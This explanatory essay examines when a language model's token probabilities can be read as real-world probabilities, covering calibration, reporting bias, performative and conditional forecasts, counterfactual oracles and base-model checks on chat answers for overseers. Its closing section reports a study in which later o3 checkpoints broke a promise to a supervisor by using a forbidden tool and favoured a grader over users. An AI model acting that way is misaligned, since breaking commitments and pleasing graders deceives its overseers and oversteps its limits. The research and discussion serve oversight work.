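One task is to estimate how text is distributed. If people write "heads" in 75% of their sentences about such tosses, the correct probability for "heads" is 75%, even though the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. Another task is to give the best answer when someone asks for a prediction. The correct probability for "heads" is then 100%, because always giving the likelier answer is right most often, as with the flu diagnoses earlier. A third task is to estimate how likely the event is. The correct output is then 60%, which the model can give by writing "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the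 model's answer is a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome.

Pretraining prepares a model for the text task, and reward training prepares it for the best-answer task. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a category error to describe chat models' extreme token probabilities as a calibration failure. They imagine two models that both answer a question about a person's date of birth with 22 March 1958, one of them adding that it isn't sure. If neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time, so the probability of generating the date doesn't measure how sure either model is. This fairly describes what reward training aims at, but an overseer who reads the token probability as confidence will still be misled, whether or not we call this a calibration failure.

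They prefer stated probabilities because these do not conflict with accuracy. A model loses accuracy if it spreads its answers 60–40, but not if it writes "60%", which is the most accurate answer to the question it was asked. They add that developers can improve stated probabilities with ordinary post-training, but can remove a tilt towards "heads" from token probabilities only by changing the training data or the loss. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that listing options with a number beside each is impractical for long outputs such as stories. As one remedy, they suggest having the model reason its way to an explicit statistical model, such as a logistic regression, and take the probability from that.

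### Wording, stray probability and labels

Some of the gaps between text and event come only from the form of the answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that different phrasings of the same answer compete for probability. Take the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" and suppose a base model gives these probabilities:

| String | Probability | Answer it expresses |
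|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30% | Canada |
| United States | 25% | United States |
| USA | 20% | United States |
| America | 15% | United States |
| Mexico | 10% | Mexico |

The United States is the most likely answer, at 60%, even though "Canada" is the most likely string. These numbers are invented, but Holtzman and colleagues report a real case. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "Canada" higher when they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A."

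Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic opening such as "the answer is:". If "U.S. of A." rises from 0.0001% to 0.1%, its ratio is 1,000. If "Canada" rises from 2% to 30%, its ratio is 15, so the correction picks "U.S. of A.", the right answer. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another set of easy science questions. The ratios can help choose an answer, but they are not probabilities and don't indicate how likely that answer is to be right.

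Adding up the probabilities of phrasings that share a meaning gives a probability for that meaning. Sampled confidence does this by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning. This works well for short factual answers but is harder for a reply such as "probably heads", since Wagner and Abend point out that it belongs to no obvious group.

Probability can also fall on strings that are not among the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this cannot change the chosen answer when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, the remaining 10% cannot reverse their order, even if all of it is on other words for a puddle.

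A user who wants a probability needs more than that. In the same example, the total for "whirlpool bath" under all its phrasings could be anywhere from 55% to 65%. Rescaling the two options to sum to one gives 61%. The range is far wider when the options have little total probability, as happened with some of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tried. If "yes" has 6% and "no" has 4%, rescaling gives "yes" 60%, but its true total could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. It helps to check the valid answers' total probability before rescaling.

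Listing the options in the prompt and adding one solved example mostly closes this gap. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests of six models from the GPT-3 era, lettered options with one example brought the options' total probability close to 100% for every model. However, a high total mainly shows that the model has picked up the format. Listing the options of MMLU questions without the questions raised the average total from zero to 67%. The prompt with the highest total also may not draw out the most knowledge, since two of the three base models were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options, which is when the total was lowest.

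Option labels also distort probabilities, because models favour some letters, digits and positions regardless of content. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which prompted five models to give answers at set frequencies, found that four of them favoured "1" over "0", while Qwen 3 leaned strongly towards whichever option came first. Suppose a model would give an answer 60% (odds of 1.5) without such a preference, but doubles the odds of anything labelled A. The answer then gets 75% as option A and 43% as option B. Averaging the two probabilities gives 59%, and averaging their log-odds gives exactly 60%. Averaging over orders and labels is therefore an effective correction that takes little compute, provided the preference is about equally strong in each position.

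Solved examples can introduce a similar bias. Holtzman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models are biased towards the most common label among the examples and the labels that come last. A user can reduce both effects by balancing the labels and shuffling the examples.

### What people write down

Changing the format does not help when the training text misrepresents the world. People tend to leave out the obvious and report the unusual, which is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats the well-known example that motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news text mentions plane crashes far more. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour. People seldom write "yellow banana", so "green banana" is overrepresented.

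The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. If an event has probability $p$ and people are $k$ times as likely to write about it when it happens as when it doesn't, its share of the reports is

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}.$$

If an event happens 1% of the time and is 50 times as likely to be reported when it happens as when it doesn't, its occurrences make up 34% of the reports. The odds in the text are $k$ times the true odds, where $k$ is this reporting ratio (50 here), so the bias adds a constant, $\log k$, to the log-odds. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds and cannot remove a constant, but a correction with an added offset can if $k$ is similar for all the questions. It rarely will be, because $k$ is very different for a coup and a routine budget vote.

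Larger models show less of this bias, at least for simple facts. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that PaLM and GPT-3 matched human judgements much better than smaller models did. A large enough corpus will contain some text that says bananas are yellow. There is less reason to expect the same improvement for rare events, because few texts state how often coups do not happen.

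The probability a model gives a sentence also depends on how closely its words are related. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In the hardest pairs, one sentence described a possible event with a word unrelated to the topic, and the other described an impossible event with a related word. For example, a car was given a parking ticket "by the explorer" or "by the brake". Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. These sentences are deliberately odd, and models did much better when the possible event was also a typical one. But the same effect could mislead forecasters who compare the probabilities of two statements about the future, since they often care about unusual events.

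Errors that people often repeat also distort a text's probability. On the multiple-choice version of the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), most models scored below chance, and larger models did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating common misconceptions. The researchers had selected the questions by testing them on GPT-3, which made them unusually hard for that model, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that the same pattern appeared in the GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 families. GPT-4 improved after RLHF, so the pattern is now mainly of historical interest for chat models, but a base model's raw probabilities can still reflect popular mistakes.

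Wagner and Abend make the point with a survey of American adults in which about 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that matched the survey would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. The share of people who hold a belief can also underestimate the probability that it is true. If 101 people answer a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a 60% share is strong evidence. This reasoning doesn't apply to popular misconceptions, because people copy them from one another. A token probability doesn't show whether the beliefs behind it were formed independently or copied.

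### Who the author seems to be, and what they could know

A base model continues a prompt as the prompt's likely author would, so its probabilities depend on who that author appears to be. Wagner and Abend treat the text as the work of an agent with beliefs and aims. The probability of the text matches the probability of the event if the agent's beliefs are correct and it reports outcomes faithfully.

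For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the probability a base model should give "heads" depends on the prompt. It should be 60% if the prompt reads like the notes of a witness who records every toss, and close to 100% if it reads like a gambler who knows the coin and wants to win calling a toss. If the prompt fits both equally well, the probability should be about 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%, which is neither the coin's probability nor anyone's belief about it. Genre has the same effect. A murder trial in a crime novel and one in a court register begin with similar words, but acquittals are probably not equally common in both.

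Solved examples reduce this ambiguity because they show what kind of author is writing and how careful that author is. Averaging over several prompts also helps, but it only reduces the effect of how each prompt happens to be worded. If all the prompts sound like newspaper opinion columns, averaging gives a better estimate of what columnists say rather than of how likely the event is.

The author's knowledge also stops at the model's training cutoff. Suppose 2% of ministers resign in a typical quarter, but users ask only about ministers caught in a recent scandal, 20% of whom resign. If the model's training data predates the scandals and it answers 2%, it is calibrated for ministers in general, but its answer is ten times too low for the ministers users ask about.

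Adding current evidence to the prompt can close much of this gap, but not all of it, because the user must find the right evidence and news articles have reporting bias. A base model may also treat the articles as the start of a collection and write another article, unless the prompt makes a forecast the natural next text.

### When the raw probabilities hold up

Despite these gaps, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics questions when answers were grouped by meaning. But the stated probabilities that Wagner and Abend recommend have done badly in some recent tests. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%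 of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. The design exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because selecting the problems with the highest estimates also selects the largest overestimates.

Results on ordinary questions are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its most confident answers, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and two models beat the human tester. Stated probabilities can therefore be good, but a user cannot assume that a particular model's are.

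The probabilities that models state can also be biased in one direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Answers of 70% and 15%, for example, add up to 15 points less than 100%. Fourteen of the sixteen models were optimistic by this measure. In eleven pairs of base and chat models, post-training determined the direction of the bias, which differed between model families. Asking for words instead of numbers adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that "possible" means about 51% on average to models and about 37% to people.

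Wagner and Abend can answer that these are failures of current models and don't refute the principle. Training does help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model that had been confident in almost all its errors became mostly unsure when wrong, and suggests that pretraining had already supplied the underlying signal. But a user choosing between two numbers today needs the one with the better record, even if the other comes from a model trained on a sound objective.

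The base models' good calibration also needs an explanation, because Wagner and Abend argue that phrasing a prompt as a question turns the task into giving the best answer. An author who is guessing should then write the most likely answer every time, and a base model that imitates this author should be overconfident. Their framework suggests why this did not happen. Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts began with five questions and their correct answers, like an answer key. The author of an answer key knows the answers and reports them, like the witness who records every toss. The model's uncertainty about what this author will write next therefore comes only from its uncertainty about the fact, so its probabilities for the possible continuations also measure its uncertainty about the fact.

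The probability of a text can be read as the probability of an event if the prompt resembles the start of a kind of text whose continuations follow the facts. One way to judge this is to imagine a thousand real documents that begin like the prompt and ask whether the share that continue with "yes" would match how often "yes" is true. It should match for quiz answers and complete tables of match results, but not for forum arguments, fiction or headlines. For a future event, a record that lists every case, such as the outcome of each central bank meeting, should work better than a news story because it includes the meetings at which nothing happened. This last point follows from the argument and is not a measured result.

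Even with a suitable prompt, a base model's probabilities may not match how often events occur. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used 2018 US Census data to test whether models could predict from ten facts about a person, such as age and sex, whether that person earned more than $50,000. The prompt named the population and the year, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the two options. These steps remove several of the gaps between the probability of a text and that of an event, but the eight base models still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20, with most of their probabilities close to 50%. The nine chat models averaged 0.32 by the same method and 0.19 when they stated a probability. For GPT-4o mini, stating a probability reduced the ECE from 0.24 to 0.05.

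The base models' probabilities contained information. The Llama 3 8B base model had an AUROC of 0.81, so it ranked people well, but its accuracy was only 38%. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so the model must have given nearly everyone a probability above 50% of earning that much. Averaging over both orders of the answer options makes a preference for one letter an unlikely cause. Temperature scaling cannot correct the error because it doesn't change which option is more probable, but adding an offset fitted to some labelled cases could.

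Cruz and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, and documents that list a person's census answers and then ask about income in multiple-choice form are presumably rare. Either could explain why these base models did worse than those in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, but the experiment doesn't show which. The evidence favours using the base model's probabilities for facts that many texts record correctly, when the prompt includes solved examples and the probabilities of different phrasings are added together. Wagner and Abend's advice is better for a chat model's token probabilities, for questions on which most of the text is opinion or selective news, and for events that require current evidence and reasoning. Neither method is reliably calibrated on tasks like the census one, so choosing between them there requires a test with known outcomes.

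## What goes wrong when someone acts on a raw probability

A correct probability estimate can still mislead the person who acts on it. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and mentioning a decision in the prompt changes what the model infers about the situation. People also tend to consult a model on unusual cases, where its general record may not apply. Chat models and trained forecasters share these problems, although they are easier to instruct than a base model.

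### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a weak bank has a 10% chance of suffering a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once, if nobody publishes a forecast. A base model correctly gives 10%, and a newspaper prints the figure. Depositors react, and the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p,$$

where $p$ is the published probability. Printing 10% raises the chance to 14%, and printing 14% raises it to 17.6%. After about 35 such revisions the forecast would be within a percentage point of 50%, the only figure that confirms itself.

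Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a lender that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictive model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes it brings about, so retraining on those outcomes would not change it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the loss function has a suitable shape.

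A stable forecast can still do harm. A newspaper that printed 50% for every such bank would be perfectly calibrated, but it would also have raised the frequency of runs from 10% to 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same concern more generally. It shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still match them so closely that no efficient test can tell the predictions from the outcomes, and it asks whether such predictions are valuable.

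A base model's training never involves this feedback, because pretraining scores its predictions of text that people had already written, which those predictions could not affect. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that the training data therefore don't determine whether the model will allow for its own influence or ignore it when people start to act on its forecasts. That depends on how the model generalises. If it ignores its influence, it gives 10% for the bank, which is 4 points too low once the newspaper prints the figure.

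### What a score rewards when people react

Now suppose a developer trains a forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts, using the Brier score. In the bank example, the expected score is

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p)) = 0.25 - 0.8\,(p - 0.5)^2.$$

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
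| 90% | 86% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The self-confirming forecast has the worst score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. The forecaster does best by announcing 0% or 100%, and the score does not favor the forecast that calms depositors over the one that ruins the bank. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases in which retraining converges to the predictions with the highest average loss.

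When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the distortion is subtler. In a version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.45 + 0.3$p$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of heads. Only a forecast of about 64% matches the resulting chance, but 75% has a slightly better expected score (0.225 instead of 0.230, where lower is better) because it makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict. The actual chance is then 67.5%, so the best-scoring forecast is 7.5 points too high.

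In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that this problem is general. They call a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after making it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. Under mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast. They also prove that, with the Brier score and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half of the forecast's influence on the outcome. For example, if announcing 100% instead of 0% would raise the chance of an event by 20 points, the error is at most 10 points.

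For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But such a rule must penalise errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might make inaccurate predictions where the penalty is small. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

Training can avoid the incentive by treating people's reaction as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then repeating the process. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, but there may be several. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Either final forecast would be honest, but depositors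 would much prefer 10%.

Developers who train forecasters on past questions mostly avoid the incentive to steer events, because the events are over before the model forecasts them. Like base models, these forecasters have never learned from the effects of their own forecasts. A user can at least tell a chat model that a newspaper will print its answer and ask it to reason about how a bank's depositors will respond. That helps only if the model can estimate the reaction, and it doesn't settle which fixed point to announce when several forecasts would each be accurate once published.

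### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, with no incentive to influence people through its answers. On a small random share of questions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. On all other questions, people read the answer but the oracle receives no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the paper calls it a counterfactual oracle.

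Their experiment also shows the design's main limitation. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see the prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 and was predicted to make 6 therefore made 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For the bank, a counterfactual oracle would give 10%, as the base model did, and be wrong by the same 4 points once people read it. The design removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the user must still correct for how readers react.

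In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes raise several practical objections to counterfactual oracles. If an answer is hidden, users will probably rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer will influence the outcome used to score the first. A similar problem arises if two companies have counterfactual oracles, because each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's answer. Together the oracles can arrive at a self-confirming forecast that neither would have made alone. Training is also slow, because if 1% of answers are hidden, the developer needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

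Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about getting the same effect by prompting, for instance by describing a world in which people ignore the model's predictions. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may treat the prompt as evidence of something strange, such as a deceptive AI system already being in control. They suggest instead that people commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then write the prompt as if it had given that result. Even then, the model's prediction might reflect the possibility that someone tampered with the generator, or that other AI systems would work out what the model would have predicted and act on that.

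They also suggest asking only about times before the model existed, when its forecasts could not have affected the outcome. This excludes most of what forecasters want to know, and a model that takes its own existence into account may favour histories that lead to its creation. All these worries concern models that reason about their own place in the world. A base model that answers with a single token can do little of this reasoning, so its more likely failing is that it doesn't account for how readers will react.

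### Forecasts conditional on the response

An overseer often asks about a danger in order to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If a warning of an 80% chance of failure leads to a successful repair, it will look like a bad forecast in the records even though it was useful.

Sometimes a self-defeating forecast has no correct value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. If an outbreak never happens with distancing and always happens without it, a forecast above 50% makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting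 no outbreak with distancing and an outbreak without it, because both predictions stay true whatever the officials do.

Proper scoring rules can still reward a false answer to this pair of questions. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 40% with distancing and 95% without, and officials choose the option with the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the officials choose distancing, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster falsely says that an outbreak is certain with distancing, the officials do nothing. The accurate forecast of 95% then has an expected score of 0.05, and nobody tests the false one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent such problems in general. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster partly according to how well the decision turns out.

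Conditional forecasts also work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Such a hidden factor is often present when a user describes a decision to a language model.

### A decision in the prompt counts as evidence

Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. If someone in the prompt has left the San Francisco Bay Area, the model may infer a family reason or even an earthquake. It also treats a decision as evidence of what led people to make it.

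Suppose 10% of AI systems of some kind are dangerous, and their operators shut down 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. An overseer who wants to know what a shutdown would achieve writes a prompt that begins by reporting one. Given that text, the probability that the system was dangerous is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 57\%.$$

Suppose also that a dangerous system causes serious harm 50% of the time if it keeps running and 10% of the time if its operators shut it down, and that safe systems cause none.

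| | Shut down | Left running |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system was dangerous, given the text | 57% | 4% |
| Chance of harm, given the text | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Chance of harm if operators did this to every system | 1% | 5% |

The middle row contains conditional probabilities. They are correct as predictions about systems that operators did or did not shut down, but an overseer who used them to choose would leave the system running. The last row contains causal probabilities, which describe the decision's effects. The chance of danger stays at 10% there, because shutting a system down does not make it more likely to have been dangerous.

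A shutdown can also be evidence that a system is dangerous while reducing that danger, and the two can cancel out. Suppose a shutdown cuts a dangerous system's risk of harm from 10% to 4%, and the systems left running are safer ones with a risk of about 4%. The text would then give about the same chance of harm with and without a shutdown, even though the shutdown reduced the risk. The forecasting company FutureSearch tells customers in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* that two nearly identical conditional forecasts show that the condition has no bearing on the outcome. This advice is unsafe for anyone who wants to know what the condition would cause.

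Chat models that reason can also give conditional probabilities that are easily mistaken for causal effects. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave 62% if US legislators paused frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if they did not. It had put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and it explained that such a sudden change of policy would almost certainly follow some great shock. These are sensible conditional forecasts, but a legislator who saw only the two numbers might conclude that a pause causes disasters. Users could see this problem in the model's written reasoning, although the reasoning did not correct it. A raw probability from a base model comes with no explanation to warn them.

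### Asking for the effect of a decision

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (November 2026) reported on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute about whether AI forecasters can handle conditional questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters.

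They suggested combining many conditional forecasts and were unenthusiastic about simply telling a model to answer the causal question. In the shutdown example, a user would ask for the chance of harm separately for dangerous and safe systems, then weight each answer by how common that kind of system is before anyone decides whether to shut it down. For a shutdown, this gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%, the right answer. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a model.

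The method works only if the user includes every important factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. The user should also leave out anything the decision changes. For example, splitting the cases by whether the system later sent a suspicious message would hide part of the shutdown's effect. Prompting has a further limit because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a user can condition a model only on observations, not on facts. If a prompt says that an audit found a system dangerous, the model may still assign some probability to the audit being wrong.

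FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person shortly before the choice, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to include how other people would react. The company considers this reliable only when a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon, and cannot easily reverse the choice. Grant decisions usually meet these conditions. The first three also make the model less likely to attribute the decision to some unseen event. But FutureSearch judges the method by reading the model's reasoning, not by measuring effects, and says the method did not fix the training pause example.

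A decision's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternative. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses this by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can run the same game twice with a single change and compare the outcomes. Forecasters receive a report on the state of the game and predict what follows. The results may not carry over fully to real events, but the benchmark can test whether a model distinguishes a decision's effect from the circumstances that usually surround it.

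A base model follows instructions poorly, so a user has to put the causal question into the text itself. For example, the prompt could describe a trial in which the operators chose at random which systems to shut down. In that trial, a shutdown is not evidence that the system was dangerous, so the model's probability should reflect only the shutdown's effect. This assumes that the model fully accounts for the random choice, even though most shutdowns in its training data happened for a reason.

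### The cases people choose to ask about

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on particular kinds of question, as in the earlier example of trivia and medicine, and those may be the kinds people ask about. Suppose a company has a model estimate the chance that various plans will succeed. Half the plans are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and within each half the model gives 30%, 50% and 70% equally often.

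| Model's estimate | Familiar plans that succeed | Unfamiliar plans that succeed | All plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimates for unfamiliar plans are noise. The managers need no help with familiar plans, so they consult the model only about unfamiliar ones. They compare three plans at a time and carry out the one with the highest estimate. At least one of the three gets 70% in 19 cases out of 27, and the highest estimate averages 63%, but the chosen plans succeed only half the time. If the managers compare ten plans, the highest estimate averages almost 70%, but the chosen plans succeed no more often. Decision analysts call this kind of overestimate the optimizer's curse.

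Choosing the plan with the highest estimate does harm because the estimates vary more than the plans' real chances do. If 70% of the unfamiliar plans rated 70% succeeded, and the errors for different plans were unrelated, the chosen plans would succeed as often as the model predicted. The excess variation in estimates is also why Khaitan and colleagues' test on open problems exaggerated ChatGPT's overconfidence.

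A fresh estimate can remove some of this bias. The managers could choose a plan using one prompt, then reword the prompt and use the second estimate for that plan. If the noise comes from the wording, the second estimate in this example averages 50%, the correct value. If the model makes a consistent error about the plan, the second estimate will also be too high. Additional reasoning has the same limit. A model given only the winning plan also can't adjust for the nine that lost unless the user mentions them.

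People also consult forecasters in unusual situations, where more capable models can do worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models gave worse probability distributions for quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as happens in finance and epidemics. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes agents, including some based on Claude Opus 4.6, that kept relying on historical patterns after the situation had changed. It covers only failures selected for study, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

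An overseer should therefore keep a separate record of the cases where he consulted the model, and fit any correction to those cases. A hundred resolved cases are enough to reveal an overestimate of 20 percentage points, since the standard error of a success rate near 50% is then 5 points. The record is misleading if his response changed the outcomes, for example when a warning led to a repair. When the stakes allow it, he can leave a small random share of forecasts unread and score those separately, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle design.

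## Using base-model probabilities to check a chat model's answers

An overseer must decide whether to accept a chat model's answer or send it for review. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the chat model's own estimate of this is often too low. A base model can provide a second estimate, but it helps only if it assigns low probability to enough of the chat model's wrong answers.

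### The review threshold

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, an uncaught error counts as a loss of 10, and a review always finds the error. If the chance of error is $e$, accepting the answer has an expected loss of $10e$, and reviewing it has a loss of 1. The overseer should therefore review when $10e > 1$, or when $e$ exceeds 10%. If reviews find only 80% of errors, each review reduces the expected loss from errors by $8e$, and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

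Suppose a chat model answers 1,000 questions, reports an average confidence of 95%, and is right 80% of the time. On half the answers it reports 97% and is right 95% of the time, and on the other half it reports 93% and is right 65% of the time. Every reported chance of error is below 10%, so an overseer who trusts the reports accepts every answer. He expects to lose 500 but loses 2,000.

| What the overseer does | Reviews | Errors he accepts | Total loss |
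|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the reported confidence | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Knows only that 80% of the answers are right | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reviews the 500 least confident answers | 500 | 25 | 750 |

The last row needs only discrimination, because the number of reviews is fixed. The overseer needs calibration to work out that 500 is a sensible number, or to apply a fixed threshold to each answer as it arrives.

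A reviewer also needs calibrated probabilities when some errors do more harm than others. An answer with a 4% chance of an error with a loss of 50 has an expected loss of 2, while one with a 15% chance of an error with a loss of 10 has an expected loss of 1.5. The first answer is more important to review, but a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers would check the second one first.

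### How many errors the second reader has to doubt

The overseer could correct the chat model's confidence using labelled answers, or fit it to the base model's confidence as described earlier. Both corrections mostly preserve the chat model's ranking of its answers. Scoring the answers with the base model can change the ranking, because the base model may assign a low probability to an answer that the chat model would give every time.

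Suppose the overseer reviews only the answers that the base model doubts, and that the base model doubts 10% of the 800 right answers. If it also doubts a share $h$ of the 200 wrong ones, the total loss is

$$\underbrace{80 + 200h}_{\text{reviews}} + \underbrace{10 \times 200\,(1-h)}_{\text{uncaught errors}} = 2080 - 1800h.$$

If the base model flags 70% of the errors, the loss is 820. If it flags only 40%, the loss is 1,360, and the overseer would do better to review everything. The break-even point between the two approaches is 60%. To bring the loss below the 750 achievable with the chat model's own ranking, the base model would have to flag about 74% of the errors.

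Shared gaps in knowledge make these figures hard to reach. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so both lack any fact missing from the pretraining text unless the chat model got it from post-training or a search. If the text repeats a popular mistake, both may give it with high confidence. The base model may also assign low probability to correct answers that depend on something only the chat model has learned or looked up, which adds needless reviews. Nobody appears to have measured $h$ for a frontier chat model and its own base model, but an overseer can estimate it from a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong.

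### A reader that nobody trained to please a grader

A base model may be uncertain about different answers than a chat model is, partly because only the chat model has been trained to score well with a grader, meaning the person, reward model or program that scores a model's answers during training. A chat model that has learned what its grader rewards may write answers that look right to whoever checks them, and may express confidence in those answers for the same reason.

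*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces this tendency. The study used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of an early checkpoint and two of a late one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy of each checkpoint, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a difference between the copies should show how much the model acts on its beliefs about the grader.

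Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

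A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less when neither party in the conflict was the grader.

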